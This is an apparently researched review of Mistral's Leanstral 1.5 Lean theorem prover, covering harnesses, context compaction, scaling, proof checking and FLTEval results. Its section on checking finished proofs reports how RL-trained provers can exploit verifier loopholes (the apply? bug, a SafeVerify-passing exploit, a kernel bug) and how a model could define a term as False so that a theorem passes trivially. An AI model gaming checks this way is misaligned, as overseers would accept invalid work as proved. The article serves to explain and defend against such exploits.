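Sonnet succeeded in about 50 of 120 attempts with lean-lsp-mcp, compared with 39 with the compiler alone. Nearly all of the difference came from the medium problems, where its success rate rose from 5% to 30%. Sonnet solved none of the hard problems with any of the tools.

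This is modest evidence for lean-lsp-mcp. There were only two runs per problem, each limited to 300 seconds, whereas Leanstral may work for hours. The costs and times cover only the 18 problems that Sonnet solved with all three sets of tools, 16 of them easy, so they are weak evidence about expensive proofs. Viennot and colleagues also could not rule out that Sonnet had seen published solutions or had trained with lean-lsp-mcp. They did not test Leanstral. It could well gain more from the server than Sonnet did, given how Mistral trained the first version, but that is a guess.

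Moalla and colleagues found a larger effect when they gave models more time. They removed the harness's search tools, language server and scratchpad for testing code, leaving only a file that Lean checked after every edit. Gemini 3 Flash then solved 49 of the 100 Putnam problems instead of 69. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, solved 49 of 100 advanced algebra problems instead of 63. Adding back the scratchpad or any single search tool recovered most of the loss, and removing any one tool from the full set reduced the number solved by at most four. Having some way to look things up or test code evidently matters much more than which one it is.

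A harness also has to keep the model working on the proof. In the same study, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 63 of the algebra problems in Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and 73 after Moalla and colleagues added their Lean tools and prompt. It solved 83 in their harness, which starts another round whenever the checker rejects a proof. On one problem, Claude Code with the Lean tools submitted the same file 170 times.

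### Continuing past the context limit

A long session fills the model's context. The context holds 256,000 tokens, but Mistral AI's model card recommends using at most 200,000, and its sample configuration for Vibe sets `auto_compact_threshold` to 168,000. Mistral AI's *configuration reference* defines this setting as the number of tokens that triggers automatic compaction. Vibe then has a model, by default Leanstral itself, summarise the conversation, and the session continues from the summary. Users can also start a compaction with `/compact` and, according to Mistral AI's *Commands and slash commands*, add instructions for the summary.

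The card does not explain why the threshold is 168,000 tokens, but its sample code limits a single reply to 32,000. The two add up to 200,000, so the threshold probably leaves room for one full reply.

Filling the whole context window can make a model perform worse. *Slipstream* (2026) cites studies in which models became less accurate as their context grew, even though it still contained all the relevant information. Moalla and colleagues saw something similar in Lean when they varied the number of turns (steps of reasoning and tool use) between summaries. Gemini 3 Flash solved 50 Putnam problems with a summary after every turn, 72 with one every ten turns, and 60 with one every 200. Long stretches without a summary were cheap, though, because providers charge much less for text the model has already processed.

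*Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) criticises thresholds like Leanstral's because the agent may work for a long time with outdated and mistaken material in its context before it reaches the limit. Summarising at fixed intervals, on the other hand, can interrupt the agent in the middle of a subtask. Compacting earlier than 168,000 tokens might therefore help Leanstral, but the model card and announcement report no test of other thresholds.

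### What a summary can lose

In Lean work, the most valuable results, such as proved lemmas, are usually saved to disk, where compaction doesn't affect them. The summary has to preserve everything else, such as which approaches failed and why, the names of useful library lemmas, and the plan for the remaining goals. The model also has to remember the saved lemmas in order to use them. Moalla and colleagues warn in their summariser's prompt that the prover "routinely loses proved helper lemmas and repeats dead-end name guesses".

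*Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) points out that a summary also compresses the agent's newest insights, so the agent has to use tokens to rediscover what it had just worked out.

A summary can also state a guess as fact. In the session above, the model could not prove `Even n`. If it summarised this as "the theorem fails for odd n", it would have no record after compaction of how it reached that conclusion, and it might spend the next 100,000 tokens trying to disprove a true theorem. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) examined 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems and found that most ask for decisions and next steps as well as facts. In most of the failed runs it analysed, the agent had followed a specific entry in a summary. Moalla and colleagues have their summariser write "You believed" or "You concluded" before such claims,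 and state as fact only the contents of the file and Lean's messages.

Losses add up over a long session. As *RECAP* (2026) describes, each new summary covers the previous summary and the work since then, so a detail from the beginning has to survive every compaction. Leanstral went through 22 compactions in the longest run Mistral has published, a proof about AVL trees that took 2.7 million tokens. If each compaction had a 95% chance of keeping a given detail, the chance of it surviving all 22 would be 0.95²², or about 32%. Leanstral still finished the proof, perhaps because the file held most of what it needed.

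Summaries are still much better than none. When Moalla and colleagues ran the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash without them, it solved 554 of 672 Putnam problems at an average cost of $1.96. With summaries, it reached the same number for $0.69 and went on to solve 598. Giving the summariser the full history made little difference, though. With Gemini 3 Flash, summaries of the whole transcript led to 69 solved problems, compared with 67 for summaries based mainly on the latest proof file, the model's own account of its attempt and Lean's feedback. *OProver* (2026) drops the history and gives its prover only the theorem, the last attempt, Lean's feedback on that attempt and some related proofs.

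Mistral trained Leanstral on tasks that run through several compactions, so the model had a chance to learn what to write in its summaries. The training signal for this is weak because, as *RECAP* notes, a summary's effect on the final reward depends on everything the agent does afterwards. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) tests compaction more directly by compacting the context of a successful run partway through and checking whether the agent can still finish. Mistral's announcement doesn't include a result of this kind.

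### What a larger token budget buys

The announcement shows how Leanstral's scores change when it gets more tokens. Mistral gave it eight attempts at each of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of Putnam problems in Lean, and varied the token budget per attempt. The two right-hand columns are calculated from the reported scores.

| Tokens per attempt | Problems solved | Extra problems per doubling | Share of unsolved problems solved per doubling |
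|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 44 | | |
| 200,000 | 244 | 100 | 17% |
| 1 million | 493 | 107 | 31% |
| 4 million | 587 | 47 | 31% |

Going from 50,000 to 200,000 tokens adds 200 problems over two doublings, or 100 per doubling. Going from 200,000 to 1 million adds 249 over 2.32 doublings, or about 107 per doubling. Going from 1 million to 4 million adds 94 over two doublings, or 47 per doubling.

If the evaluation used the 168,000-token threshold, an attempt with 50,000 tokens never reached a compaction, while one with 4 million could have more than 20. Leanstral solved 343 of its 587 problems only with budgets above 200,000 tokens, so it must have solved most of them after at least one compaction. This is good evidence that Leanstral can use a long session, but it doesn't show how much the summaries helped, since DeepSeek also solved many problems with little more than the saved file.

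The gain per doubling fell by more than half in the last step. The method may have been reaching its limits, but many solvable problems were left. Almost all of the 85 problems that Leanstral missed have proofs that an AI model can find. Moalla and colleagues solved 670 of the benchmark's 672 problems with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in a single run per problem, and they solved the last two with repeated attempts after the benchmark's maintainers had corrected some statements.

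But only 179 problems were still unsolved at 1 million tokens, compared with 428 at 200,000. The last column of the table allows for this. Each doubling solved about 31% of the remaining problems, both between 200,000 and 1 million tokens and between 1 million and 4 million. The remaining problems were presumably harder, so an unchanged share is a good result. The slowdown seems to reflect the smaller number of problems left, and there is no sign yet that longer attempts had stopped working. If the rate held for another doubling, 8 million tokens would add about 26 problems, but two intervals are little evidence for a forecast.

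The method could also use its tokens more efficiently. *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean* (2026) argues that with fixed budgets, many attempts go to targets that are unlikely to be proved. It describes a controller that uses failed attempts to decide whether to carry on or start again with a new breakdown of the problem. On part of PutnamBench, the controller reached the same accuracy with 28.9% less budget, equivalent to about half a doubling.

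Mistral's experiment also doesn't show whether one long attempt is better than several attempts. Eight attempts of 4 million tokens can use up to 32 million per problem, and the announcement gives no curve for a single attempt. Moalla and colleagues compared the two approaches using Gemini 3.1 Pro on five previously open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A single long attempt succeeded 82.5% of the time at an average cost of $138, while groups of three attempts needed $202 to do at least as well. With still larger budgets, repeated attempts reached higher success rates.

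### The strongest scaling?

Mistral describes its curve as "the strongest test-time scaling we have seen from a formal-reasoning model". Test-time scaling means getting better results by spending more computation on each problem, without retraining the model. The announcement supports the claim with figures for Leanstral only. A proper test would run several provers on the same problems, with the same number of attempts and over the same range of budgets. The budgets would be measured in money or computation, because a token takes far more of either on some models than on others. Moalla and colleagues note that papers in this field very rarely compare systems this way.

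It would also need a definition of "strong". Part of Leanstral's steep rise comes from its low starting point. It gained 543 problems between the smallest and largest budgets in the table, but a prover that solved 400 at the smallest budget could gain at most 272.

Leanstral's curve is not unusually steep compared with that of Aleph Prover, a system from the company Logical Intelligence. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) lists Aleph's PutnamBench results as of January: 500 problems solved with a limit of $100 per problem, 637 with $400 and 668 with $1,400. On average, each doubling of the limit solved more than half of the problems still open, compared with 31% for Leanstral. This doesn't refute Mistral's claim, because Aleph is a larger system, not a single model trained for formal reasoning, and it may have improved during the several weeks over which Logical Intelligence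 published these results. Aleph also cost an average of $23 to $68 per problem.

DeepSeek V4 Flash, a general-purpose model, also improved quickly in the harness of Moalla and colleagues. In single attempts, it solved 69.5% of PutnamBench at an estimated average of $0.40 per problem and 89.0% at $1.08. That result appeared in October, almost four months after Mistral made its claim.

Moalla and colleagues also ran Leanstral 1.5 itself, on 100 of the Putnam problems. It was the cheapest model they compared for solving any number of problems up to 72. Beyond that, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the better choice, and it solved 99. The costs for Leanstral are estimates based on the price of Mistral Small 4, and they did not use the harness Mistral recommends. The result is stronger evidence that Leanstral is a cheap way to solve the easier two-thirds of a problem set than that it scales exceptionally well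 on the rest.

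## How a finished proof is checked, and what can slip through

In March 2026, Mistral AI described running several attempts in parallel with "Lean as a perfect verifier". If Lean never accepts a bad proof, one good attempt in a batch is enough, and nobody has to read the others. Lean's kernel comes close to this ideal, but it checks only whether a proof establishes a given formal statement from given definitions and axioms. A file can compile even if the kernel never checked the theorem, and the formal statement can be wrong. In July 2026, the kernel also turned out to have a serious bug.

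### What Lean's approval covers

Lean's editor puts two blue check marks beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof. According to the official guide, *Validating a Lean Proof* in the Lean Language Reference, these are enough for everyday work by people who are honestly trying to write a valid proof. But they don't reveal gaps in the lemmas that the proof uses. In the earlier session about n² + n, the theorem `sq_add_self_even` would already have had its check marks while the lemma it relied on, `even_mul_next`, still had `sorry` in place of a proof.

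The command `#print axioms sq_add_self_even` exposes the gap by listing every axiom the theorem depends on, including those its lemmas use. Here the list would contain `sorryAx`, the axiom behind `sorry`. For a finished proof, only Lean's three standard axioms should appear. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal, just as 1:00 and 13:00 are the same position on a 12-hour clock. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any type that has one.

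Proofs that run compiled code need extra care. A tactic can settle a long calculation by running it as an ordinary program instead of having the kernel work through it. This is faster, but the user has to trust Lean's whole compiler, and `#print axioms` lists `Lean.trustCompiler`. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how Trail of Bits, a security company, got blue check marks on a nonsensical proof of the theorem by using a fault in a function that cuts up strings. The fault was outside the kernel and affected all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1.

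Lean's developers put unreviewed AI-written proofs in the same category as malicious ones. This makes sense even if the model doesn't intend to cheat, because reinforcement learning can teach it to trigger a bug that lets invalid proofs earn a reward.

At least one prover has benefited from such a bug. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) found that at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a 2025 Lean model, proved nothing. One was for miniF2F, a collection of competition problems, and two were for PutnamBench and came from the model's 7-billion-parameter version. All three used `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for a useful step. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug in this tactic could make Lean drop a theorem before the kernel checked it, without an error or the usual warning about `sorry`.

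Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained with reinforcement learning "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". Three proofs are not enough to show this, since a model that often writes `apply?` will sometimes hit the bug by chance. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody had asked it to. He works on Lean and its checkers, so he would probably hear of such a case. Developers still need a check that rejects these proofs, because a proof that hits the bug by chance earns the same reward as one that exploits it deliberately.

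### SafeVerify, step by step

SafeVerify is a program that compares a submission with a reference file, called the target. Suppose the target contains the theorem about the sum of two even numbers, with `sorry` as its proof, and a model submits a file with the proof filled in. Once both files have compiled, SafeVerify works through them as follows, according to Reservoir's *SafeVerify*, the tool's page in Lean's package index:

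1. It runs every definition and theorem in both files through the kernel again. This exposes any theorem that a program added to Lean's records without a kernel check.
2. For each item in the target, it looks for one in the submission with the same name, kind and type. A theorem's type is its statement, so if the model had proved only that a + a is even, SafeVerify would report a "theorem type mismatch". It also reports an error if the theorem is missing, as it would be after the `apply?` bug.
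3. It compares the contents of definitions. Otherwise a model could leave a theorem's wording alone and change the meaning of a term in it. The contents may differ only if the target's definition depends on `sorry`, because then the model is supposed to complete it.
4. It collects the axioms behind the submission and rejects any beyond the three standard ones. This excludes `sorry` as well as calculations by compiled code.
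5. It rejects definitions marked `unsafe`, for which Lean's normal guarantees don't hold.

The submission can contain as many extra lemmas as the model likes, since SafeVerify only requires everything in the target to be there.

SafeVerify doesn't recheck imported libraries. If a complete definition refers to an unfinished one, SafeVerify lets the model rewrite both, so the person who writes the target has to watch for this. The developers suggest compiling submissions in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because Lean code can change files on the computer while it compiles.

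Mistral uses its own published fork, or modified copy, of SafeVerify. The fork's README, on Reservoir's *SafeVerify* page, lists the same main checks but doesn't describe Mistral's changes, so finding them requires comparing the code.

In its announcement, Mistral AI mentions the fork only as the final check in the code-agent training environment. In the multiturn environment, an attempt succeeds "if the proof compiles". Taken literally, this is a much weaker test, because even a file with `sorry` compiles. Mistral presumably excluded such obvious cases, but it doesn't explain in the announcement how it did so or how it checked the proofs behind its benchmark scores.

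### Comparator

Comparator, the Lean developers' own tool for the same job, is designed for submissions that might be attacks. The user writes the theorem statement in a trusted file, called the challenge. Comparator builds the submission in a sandbox and exports the finished proof to a plain format. Outside the sandbox, it validates the export, replays the proof in the kernel and compares its statement with the one in the challenge. Users can add a check with nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, according to Reservoir's *Comparator*.

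The export is the most important difference. SafeVerify loads compiled files directly, and a maliciously built file can contain data that no normal Lean program would produce. Comparator treats the compiled file as untrusted and rebuilds the proof from the export. *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026), posted in January 2026, presented a false proof that passed SafeVerify but not Comparator. SafeVerify's developer released a fix within hours.

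Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend Comparator but write that it doesn't address the `apply?` bug. Judging by the documentation, Comparator should address it, because a theorem that Lean dropped would be missing from the export.

SafeVerify skips the sandbox and the export, so it is presumably faster. Speed matters in training because the model makes a huge number of attempts. Comparator is the better choice for a published result, and the official guide calls it the "gold standard". Users still have to trust the sandbox, Comparator itself and the statement in the challenge. They also have to trust Lean's kernel unless they add a second one.

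### The kernel bug of July 2026

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with the help of AI. The conjecture states that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Kumar's proof was wrong, even though it contained no `sorry` and the kernel accepted it.

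De Moura, Lean's creator, gives the details in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). Three days after Kumar's post, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of `False`, the statement that is never true. Any statement follows from `False`, so the bug made it possible to "prove" anything. The developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report and released it the same day in Lean 4.32.2.

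The bug concerned inductive types, which define a kind of data by listing the ways to build it. A tree, for example, can be a single leaf or a node with smaller trees attached. When one such type appears inside another, the kernel constructs an auxiliary type to handle it. This step dropped some parameters, so the kernel never checked them, and they could contain an invalid expression. The fix added the missing check, and a later change made the kernel check these parameters more strictly.

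Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug, because the part of Lean that reads such code catches the invalid expression. An attacker had to use metaprogramming, writing a program that passes definitions directly to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting metaprogramming. De Moura rejected this, arguing that an attacker could also tamper with compiled files or memory and that the kernel has to reject bad definitions by itself.

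The bug affected all versions before 4.32.2 and a preview of 4.33.0, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844*. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that Comparator did not protect against it. Another checker, lean4lean, which had copied this part of the kernel's design, did not protect against it either. Nanoda did not have this bug, but an older version had a different one, and Kumar's proof exploited both. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

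Mistral released Leanstral 1.5 four weeks before the fix, so every version of Lean that Mistral could have used for its published results had the bug. The bug is very unlikely to have raised the scores, since triggering it took an elaborate construction that a normal proof would not contain. Rechecking the proofs with current versions of Lean and nanoda would show whether it did.

Lawrence Paulson, the computer scientist who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that systems like Lean put too much into the kernel because they store every proof as an object for it to check. The usual defence is that other programs can check these objects independently. Paulson compared the stored proofs to a spare car that someone tows everywhere but that doesn't work when the first one breaks down. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had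 caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

De Moura's post-mortem, published two days later, reports that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI model specialised in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in the kernel, and that nanoda caught all the ones he found. So a second kernel does help, but it has to be up to date, and it helps less against someone who deliberately searches for a proof that fools both, as the Collatz case showed.

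Lean's developers have since added much stronger protection. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command, `lake check --paranoid`, that rechecks a project with the official kernel and four others. Under Breitner's supervision, Anthropic's Claude wrote a Lean proof that one of these, con-leche, can never accept a proof of `False`, assuming that a standard kind of set theory is consistent. This rules out programming mistakes like the one in July, but a bug in the compiler that builds con-leche could still introduce errors. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler, and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm.

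The extra safety adds little time, since Con-leche can check all of mathlib in about 100 seconds. Breitner recounts that people used it in November 2026 to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Leanstral's users can therefore now check its proofs more thoroughly than was possible at its release.

### When the problem is wrong

A better kernel does nothing about a bad statement. Benchmarks are collections of statements that people or models have translated into Lean, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined five widely used ones. Their programs look for typical mistakes and sometimes prove that a statement is defective. Several of the benchmarks exist in competing versions, so the study covers 13 datasets with 10,318 problems, many of them duplicates. It produced 4,833 warnings and 398 proven defects:

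| Benchmark | Problems | Warnings | Proven defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath, full set | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| ProofNet, original | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| miniF2F, seven versions | 244–488 each | 37–193 each | 0–13 each |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |

The total also includes a smaller selection from FormalMath and a corrected version of ProofNet, with seven proven defects between them.

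Half of the proven defects, 199, are uses of axioms or `sorry` in ProverBench, which a model might be able to cite instead of finding a proof. Another 79 are statements with a counterexample. Warnings may be harmless. For example, Lean defines any number divided by zero as zero, so the program issues a warning when it can't prove that a divisor is nonzero. When the researchers had Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash review the ProverBench warnings, it dismissed 35% of them, and none of the dismissed warnings was a confirmed fault.

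Subtraction causes similar trouble. In Lean's natural numbers, 2 − 3 is 0, because there are no negative numbers. One FormalMath problem is to show that every number of the form a² + 1 also has the form b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive integers. Setting b = a + 2 proves this. In the Lean version, however, b² − 4b is 0 for every b from 1 to 4, so b² − 4b + 5 is never less than 5 and cannot equal 2, which is 1² + 1. The translated statement is therefore false, and no prover can prove it.

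Another mistake makes a problem far too easy. The original problem gives a sequence in which, for every positive n, the terms whose positions divide n add up to 2ⁿ, and asks for a proof that n divides the nth term. The Lean version omits the condition that n is positive. Mathlib's list of divisors of 0 is empty, so for n = 0 the assumption becomes 0 = 1. No sequence satisfies this, so a prover can prove the theorem from the contradiction without doing any of the intended mathematics.

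Some translations leave out part of the question. One problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases where equality holds, but a miniF2F version contains only the inequality. Sometimes the original is already wrong. ProverBench includes an equation whose published solution has two variables swapped.

Finding such errors takes mathematical judgement, and experts can disagree. Ammanamanchi and colleagues criticise the translation of a ProofNet exercise about linear maps because it leaves out an assumption they call essential, that a space has finite dimension. By the axiom of choice, the result also holds in infinite dimensions, so the translation is true even though it differs from the textbook.

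Language models can help find translation errors but can't replace an expert. One study tested two models on 92 problems with known labels, asking about six types of error for each. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. Both models were much better at detecting when a translation left something out than when it misrepresented the original.

Faulty statements can raise or lower benchmark scores. After the researchers corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove, the number solved rose from 0 to 3 for DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and from 0 to 2 for Kimina-Prover-8B. On ProofNet, where many faulty statements were too weak, repairs lowered the scores. A benchmark score can therefore be wrong even if every proof is valid, though 20 problems are too few to estimate the size of the effect.

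The study gives no error rate for Leanstral's main scores because it did not cover PutnamBench or FATE, a set of abstract algebra problems on which Mistral also reported results. PutnamBench has had faults too, and its maintainers corrected some of its statements in 2026.

### Four questions about Leanstral's results

In November 2026, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard explained how to interpret the claim that a proof "is checked in Lean". His Xena Project post, *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, responds to a collection of 722 mathematics papers from OpenAI, about 45% of which came with Lean code. He poses four questions, which also apply to Leanstral.

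The first is whether the Lean statement matches the informal one. The two can differ without any deception. About 38 of OpenAI's 290 Lean files don't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that they did. Checking the match can also be a lot of work. To understand the Lean statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a reader has to read about 5,600 lines of definitions.

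An outsider can partly answer this question for Leanstral's benchmark results, because the problems are public and mostly short. But Mistral doesn't specify in the announcement which versions it used. Leanstral got a perfect score on miniF2F, yet three of the seven versions that Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined contain statements with counterexamples, which can't be validly proved. If Mistral's checks were sound, it must have used another version or a corrected one. That version could still contain statements that are too weak.

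Buzzard's second question is whether the code compiles. When he tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he ran out of memory and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Proofs of Putnam problems are much smaller, but outsiders need the files to compile them, and neither Mistral's announcement nor its model card mentions any release of the benchmark proofs.

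The last two questions are whether the proof uses only the stated axioms and whether a second kernel accepts it. Outsiders can't answer these for Leanstral's reported scores either, because they don't have the files. Both checks would be routine if they did, at least for proofs of this size.

The website Artificial Wasteland has applied all four questions to a small sample, 26 of its own Lean files. *The Footprint Moved*, its report on the results, says that six kernels accepted every file. Under the newest version of Lean, though, two files no longer compiled, and eight theorems depended on a standard axiom that the site hadn't listed. Thirteen of the 26 descriptions claimed more than the files proved and needed correcting.

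Because Leanstral's weights are open, outsiders can also test Mistral's claims by running the model on the same problems, keeping the proofs and asking all four questions about each one. The proofs will differ from Mistral's, but the number of solved problems should be similar. At Mistral's estimate of about $4 per problem, repeating all of PutnamBench would cost around $2,700.

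## Gains over the first Leanstral on real repository work

Mistral AI tested both versions of Leanstral on FLTEval, its own benchmark of work on an existing Lean repository. With eight attempts per task, Leanstral 1.5 scored 43.2 and the first version scored 31.0. The extra computation that 1.5 seems to use explains little of this large improvement. Mistral's claim that 1.5 also beats Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has weaker support, because Mistral compared eight attempts by 1.5 with what was probably one by Opus.

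### Tasks from the Fermat project

The repository belongs to a project on Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. According to the project's front page, Imperial College London's *Fermat's Last Theorem*, Kevin Buzzard leads the formalisation of a proof in Lean, and Richard Taylor planned almost all of the proof's route. The initial aim was to reduce the theorem to results already known in the 1980s.

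Contributors submit their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes that the maintainers review before adding them to the repository. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, counted 744 of them. In typical examples from its list, one contributor "completed a few sorries" in a file about topology, and another proved `Hurwitz.exists_near`, a lemma that every quaternion (a number with four components) is less than distance 1 from a Hurwitz quaternion, roughly the counterpart of an integer. Other pull requests move the project to a newer mathlib or fix the typesetting of its written plan. These leave nothing for a prover to do, so FLTEval can use only some of the 744.

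For each pull request in FLTEval, the model has to complete all the formal proofs and correctly define the new mathematical concepts, according to Mistral AI's March post. Most Lean benchmarks require less. *APE-Bench* (2025) points out that miniF2F and FATE supply a formal statement and require only a proof, although in practice AI systems that prove theorems are used for repository-scale engineering. It found no systematic way to test that work. FLTEval applies to Lean an idea similar to SWE-bench, an existing benchmark for ordinary programming that takes tasks from real changes to software and checks that the model's code compiles and passes tests.

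Much of the difficulty probably comes from the definitions and supporting lemmas. *AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026) tested frontier models on 341 formalization tasks from 24 advanced mathematical sources. Success depended more on whether a model could build the definitions and lemmas missing from the library than on the area of mathematics.

### How to score a definition

Neither of Mistral's posts explains how FLTEval decides that a definition is correct. Lean can't decide this by itself, as a small invented task shows:

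```lean
def IsOdd (n : ℤ) : Prop := sorry

theorem sum_of_odd_is_even (a b : ℤ) (h₁ : IsOdd a) (h₂ : IsOdd b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
  sorry
```

A good solution defines `IsOdd n` as "there is a k with n = 2k + 1" and then proves the theorem. A bad solution defines it as `False`, so no number is odd and the theorem follows from its contradictory assumptions. The kernel accepts this proof. SafeVerify would too, because it lets a model fill in any definition that the target file leaves unfinished.

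A benchmark could catch this with extra tests, such as requiring proofs that 3 is odd and 4 is not. It could also compare the model's definition with the one in the original pull request, but it would then need to recognise equivalent definitions, such as "n leaves remainder 1 when divided by 2". Alternatively, a person or another model could judge the result. Cabannes avoided part of the problem by having mathematicians write and audit each target statement in Lean beforehand, which left the proof to the model.

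The posts also don't specify whether a model gets partial credit for finishing only some of the proofs in a pull request. The description suggests it has to finish all of them.

### The March scores

The figures below come from the March post, which gives the cost of running the whole test for Leanstral and the Claude models but not for the last three models in the table. Those three are open-weight models from the Chinese companies Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu.

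| Model | Attempts per task | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Leanstral | 1 | 21.9 | $18 |
| First Leanstral | 2 | 26.3 | $36 |
| First Leanstral | 4 | 29.3 | $72 |
| First Leanstral | 8 | 31.0 | $145 |
| First Leanstral | 16 | 31.9 | $290 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | not stated | 23.0 | $184 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | not stated | 23.7 | $549 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not stated | 39.6 | $1,650 |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 4 | 25.4 | not stated |
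| Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion parameters | not stated | about 20.1 | not stated |
| GLM-5, 744 billion parameters | not stated | about 16.6 | not stated |

The first Leanstral needed one attempt to beat Kimi and GLM, which are six to eight times its size, and two attempts to beat Qwen's four. Mistral treats four attempts by either Leanstral or Qwen as the same level of cost, but Qwen uses 17 billion parameters per token and Leanstral uses 6.5 billion. Unless Leanstral's attempts were much longer, its cost advantage over Qwen was larger than Mistral's post suggests.

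Mistral also wrote that Leanstral's score "continues to scale linearly" with more attempts, but the gains in its own table shrink. The second attempt added 4.4 points, the next two 1.5 each, the next four about 0.4 each, and the last eight about 0.1 each.

Neither post gives the number of tasks, but 139 is a reasonable guess based on the scores. If all tasks count equally and each Claude model made one attempt per task, 139 is the smallest number that can produce all three Claude scores, with Opus solving 55 tasks, Sonnet 33 and Haiku 32. Leanstral 1.5's score of 43.2 also fits, as 60 out of 139. The first version's 31.9 doesn't fit a single run, since 44 solved tasks would give 31.7 and 45 would give 32.4, but it could be an average over more than sixteen runs.

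### How much better is 1.5?

In its July announcement, Mistral AI reports that Leanstral 1.5 scored 28.9 at pass@1, up from 21.9 for the first Leanstral, and 43.2 at pass@8, up from 31.9. The 31.9 figure conflicts with the March table, where the first Leanstral scored 31.0 with eight attempts and reached 31.9 only with sixteen.

Most likely, somebody copied the number from the wrong row. Mistral could have retested the old model, but then its pass@1 score would probably have changed too, and it is still 21.9. With the March figure, the gain at eight attempts is 12.2 points (39%) instead of 11.3 (35%), so the error, if it is one, slightly understated the new model's improvement.

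With one attempt, Leanstral 1.5 scores almost as high as its predecessor did with four (29.3). Giving the first version more attempts would hardly have closed the gap. Going from eight attempts to sixteen added 0.9 points, and if each further doubling added half as much as the one before, its score would level off at about 33. Version 1.5 must therefore solve a fair number of tasks that the first version almost never solved.

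Going from one attempt to eight also helps 1.5 more, adding 14.3 points to its score compared with 9.1 for the first version. This is mildly reassuring about its training, because it shows no sign of the problem in the small-model experiment by Bailey and colleagues, where CISPO made a prover's attempts so alike that it stopped finding new proofs.

The two versions have the same size and architecture, so the improvement presumably comes mostly from training. Two other causes could have contributed.

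Part of the gain may come from the harness. In March, Mistral ran its tests in Vibe without adapting Vibe to the benchmark. Mistral did not say in its July announcement which harness it used for the new FLTEval scores. If it reused the old scores for the first Leanstral and ran 1.5 in a newer version of Vibe, the difference between the two models' scores includes the effect of any improvements to Vibe.

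The other is memory. The tasks are real pull requests to a public repository, so the human solutions are on GitHub once the maintainers merge them. Viennot and colleagues had the same concern about PutnamBench. The Fermat project is one of the best-known Lean repositories, so Mistral may well have used it for training. If 1.5 was trained on more of the project's finished code than the first version was, some of the gain may be recall. Mistral doesn't mention any precaution against this in the announcement. Scoring the model separately on pull requests written after its training data ended would be a good check.

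### What the extra points cost

Mistral says that Leanstral 1.5 surpassed Opus 4.6 "at one-seventh the cost". Opus cost $1,650 in March, and a seventh of that is about $236, though the fraction is rounded and would fit anything from $220 to $254. The first Leanstral cost $145 for eight attempts, so 1.5 seems to cost about 63% more, or roughly $29 per attempt instead of $18.

Both versions use 6.5 billion parameters per token, so the most likely reason for the higher cost is that 1.5 works longer on each attempt. This would fit the "extended long-context reasoning" in Mistral's changelog. If so, comparing the versions at eight attempts each gives 1.5 more computation.

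That advantage doesn't explain the gain, though. Sixteen attempts by the first version cost $290, more than eight attempts by 1.5, but scored 31.9, which is 11.3 points lower. The gain in the July announcement is the same, so its baseline is quite sensible for a comparison at similar cost, even if it wasn't chosen for that reason. The result is similar for small budgets. One attempt by 1.5 scored 28.9 for about $29, while two by the first version scored 26.3 for $36.

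Users did not pay any of these amounts for Leanstral. Mistral AI lists the price of Leanstral 1.5 as $0 on its model page, so the company must have calculated the amounts from an assumed price or from its own hardware costs. It doesn't specify which in either post. This matters little for comparing the two Leanstrals if Mistral used the same method for both, but it matters more for the comparison with Claude. If serving Leanstral actually cost twice the assumed amount, its cost advantage would shrink from sevenfold to three and a half, which is still large.

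### Eight attempts against one

The March table labels Leanstral's scores by number of attempts but doesn't label Claude's, so the Claude scores are probably for single attempts. If so, Opus 4.6 is clearly the stronger model. It scored 39.6 with one attempt, 10.7 points more than Leanstral 1.5. Leanstral 1.5 overtakes that score only with eight attempts.

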